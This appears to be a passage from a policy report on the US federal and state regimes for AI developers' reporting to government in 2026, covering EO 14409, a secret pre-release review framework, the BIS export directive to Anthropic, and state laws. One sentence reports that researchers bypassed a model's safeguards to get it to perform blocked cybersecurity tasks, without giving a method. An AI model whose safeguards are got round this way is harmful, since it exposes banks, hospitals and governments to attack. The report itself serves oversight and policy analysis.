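The main objection to the revocation is that the government gave up information it later wanted. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, he credited his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers, then wrote that advanced AI raised new national security considerations. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reported that Mythos prompted the order. Anthropic had held back that model from the public because it could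 expose flaws in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments.

Under the 2023 duties, officials could have learned of such a model while Anthropic was still planning it, if its training exceeded 10^26 operations, and could have asked for the results of its hacking tests. But the duties would not have let them use the model themselves, which is what they asked to do in 2026.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

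One current arrangement began before the revocation, in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their major models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By May 2026, five developers had such agreements.

A developer that signs a testing agreement gives officials access to a model to run their own tests. This addresses a weakness of section 4.2(a), under which a company that had run no biological tests had no results to report. But a developer may decline to sign, and the developers with the weakest testing have the most to lose from outside tests. Officials also do not learn about planned training runs or new computing clusters through such an agreement.

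### Executive Order 14409

In section 3 of the June 2026 order, Trump gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

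The 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to those other partners, although news reports often say they come before public release. If a developer planned to give its partners the model on 1 June and the public on 1 July, officials could have it from 2 May, two months before the public. The 30-day window was a compromise between the 90 days in an early draft and the 14 that companies had pushed for, according to Geo News.

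The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers now have to ask whether a model is covered, whereas under Biden's order they could tell whether they had to report by comparing their planned computation with a published number.

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposed a middle course in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Export-control rules have long set simple public thresholds for encryption, such as key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. De Mooy would do the same for AI, with a public screen based on computation or capability, followed by classified tests. The old threshold of 10^26 operations could serve as the screen because it reveals nothing about the tests, but it would miss dangerous models trained with less computation.

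The benchmark is also narrower than the 2023 duties were. It measures only hacking ability, whereas the first topic on Biden's interim list was biological weapons. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not meet the order's definition.

Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but he did not mention reporting. A new BIS survey under section 705 would therefore be consistent with the text, though somewhat at odds with Trump's praise for removing constraints on developers.

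### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline but has not published it. Officials presented it to companies on 4 August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to the arrangement. They could not photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so they have had to rely largely on memory.

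What is publicly known about the terms therefore comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported these:

- a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions;
- open models are outside the framework;
- during the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does;
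- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

If this account is accurate, the scheme does not cover companies that plan to publish their models' weights. Biden's order made no exception for such companies. The reported security terms protect a model while officials examine it, but unlike the old duty on weights, they do not require the developer to report how it guards its own copies.

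Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and related records. Its page on the case, Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), claims that the government set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". The plaintiff's claim is too broad, because officials hardly need a statute to look at a model that a company offers them, though they would need one to punish companies that refused.

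The government answered on 30 October by withholding all the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's report based on the government's letter and index, lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Twenty-eight are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, naming partners cleared for early access to a model. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

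The index is the best public evidence of what companies now tell the government. According to the index, the partners were drawn from "confidential customer lists" that the White House's cyber office received for national security purposes. Biden's order did not require developers to report their customers. The index also shows that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

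The government justified the secrecy by citing a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and general exemptions for national security and business secrets. It did not cite section 705(d) of the DPA, the natural choice if it had compelled the lists under that Act. The omission fits the official description of the scheme as voluntary.

Critics doubt that description. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy thought developers had probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Neither can show this from the framework itself, but the government's treatment of Anthropic that June gave companies reason to believe it.

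### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. BIS used its export-control powers, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The directive therefore applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

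The directive followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". BIS lifted the controls on 30 June, as Harris and Cho noted in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

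Section 705 lets BIS demand answers but gives it no control over the product. Using export controls, BIS took a product off the market within hours, without having to ask a question first. The 2023 duties would have been of little use in this case. Amazon's researchers had found the weakness, so Anthropic might have argued that it had not "conducted" the test. Even if BIS had asked directly, the answer would have come around 21 August under the draft rule's calendar, ten weeks after the directive.

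Anthropic accepted new reporting duties to get the controls lifted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations. The promise to report malicious activity goes further than anything on the 2023 order's list, but it applies to one company and was negotiated privately. The voluntary order issued the same month gave other developers no notice that they might have to make similar promises.

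Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* objected that a few officials had acted in private on reports that nobody outside could read. The Atlantic Council wanted a public process for restricting a model, first through executive measures and then through legislation, since a president can undo executive measures as easily as he makes them, as happened with Biden's order.

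### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. On this description, each company would learn more about its own risks and share them with an auditor, but would not have to tell the government. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and that person could ask the companies for this information.

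### The state laws

Since 2025, some states have introduced compulsory duties of their own. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The order left open whether computation used in fine-tuning counts toward the threshold, but SB 53 includes it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties under the law.

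New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Mondaq, *March 2026: Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape The AI Regulatory Landscape*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to a law firm's briefing (Mondaq, *AI: The Washington Report*, 2026).

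These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that it considered onerous, including any that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge such laws in court. The task force had filed no lawsuits by March, and the order does not itself cancel any state law.

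### What a developer must report in December 2026

Federal law imposes no general duty on AI developers to report on any of the order's three subjects. An agency or congressional committee can still demand documents from a company it is investigating, but someone must already suspect a problem.

On training plans, a developer can voluntarily ask the government whether an upcoming model is covered, which would reveal that the model exists. But the framework encourages companies to approach the government late. Axios reported that officials wanted to see models as close to release as possible. Under BIS's draft rule, officials would have learned of a training run up to six months before it started. SB 53 applies to a developer once it has started a sufficiently large training run, but doesn't require it to notify the state beforehand. None of these arrangements replaces the duty to report large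 computing clusters.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their practices for securing unreleased model weights. Under the 2023 order, developers would instead have reported the details to BIS in confidence. A published document is bound to be vaguer than a confidential report. The California law also counts unauthorized access to weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so theft alone would not trigger a report.

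Current reporting comes closest to the old duty on red-team results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk tests when they release a new model, and to say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. BIS's draft would have required quarterly reports covering internal models too. BIS could have demanded the underlying results and asked follow-up questions, while California receives a summary written by the company.

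| Subject | Date | Status | Trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | 2024 | Mandatory | BIS survey | BIS |
| | December 2026 | Voluntary | Developer asks whether a model is covered | NSA and other federal agencies |
| Computing clusters | 2024 | Mandatory | BIS survey | BIS |
| | December 2026 | None | None | None |
| Protection of weights | 2024 | Mandatory | BIS survey | BIS |
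| | December 2026 | Mandatory in California | Being a large developer above 10^26 operations | The public |
| Test results | 2024 | Mandatory | BIS survey | BIS |
| | December 2026, federal | Voluntary; officials get the model and test it | CAISI agreement or covered model | CAISI or reviewing agencies |
| | December 2026, state | Mandatory in California | Release of a model; every three months for internal use | The public; the state emergency office |
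| Serious incidents | 2024 | Not a separate subject | None | None |
| | December 2026 | Mandatory in California | Incident that meets the law's definition | The state emergency office |

California's deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, which is much faster than the quarterly cycle in BIS's draft. But its definition of an incident is narrow. Axios reported that the state laws do not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which physically hurt nobody. The White House's framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

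### Proposals in Congress

Several bills would create new federal duties. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would require transparency and outside audits and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Whether developers would report more or less under it depends on how its transparency rules compare with the state laws it would displace, especially SB 53.

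The AI Incident Reporting Act would address a gap in the 2023 scheme. As De Mooy described the bill, it would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Section 705(d) gives Congress no such right to companies' survey answers.

Commerce has concentrated on hardware. Its AI rule of 16 November 2026 restricts sales of AI chips to data centers abroad, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule concerns exports rather than the safety of developers' models.

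Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on more than half of voters' choices. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form AI legislation would take, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Many of the new chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Their committees can subpoena training plans, security records and test results from developers before Congress agrees on a reporting law.
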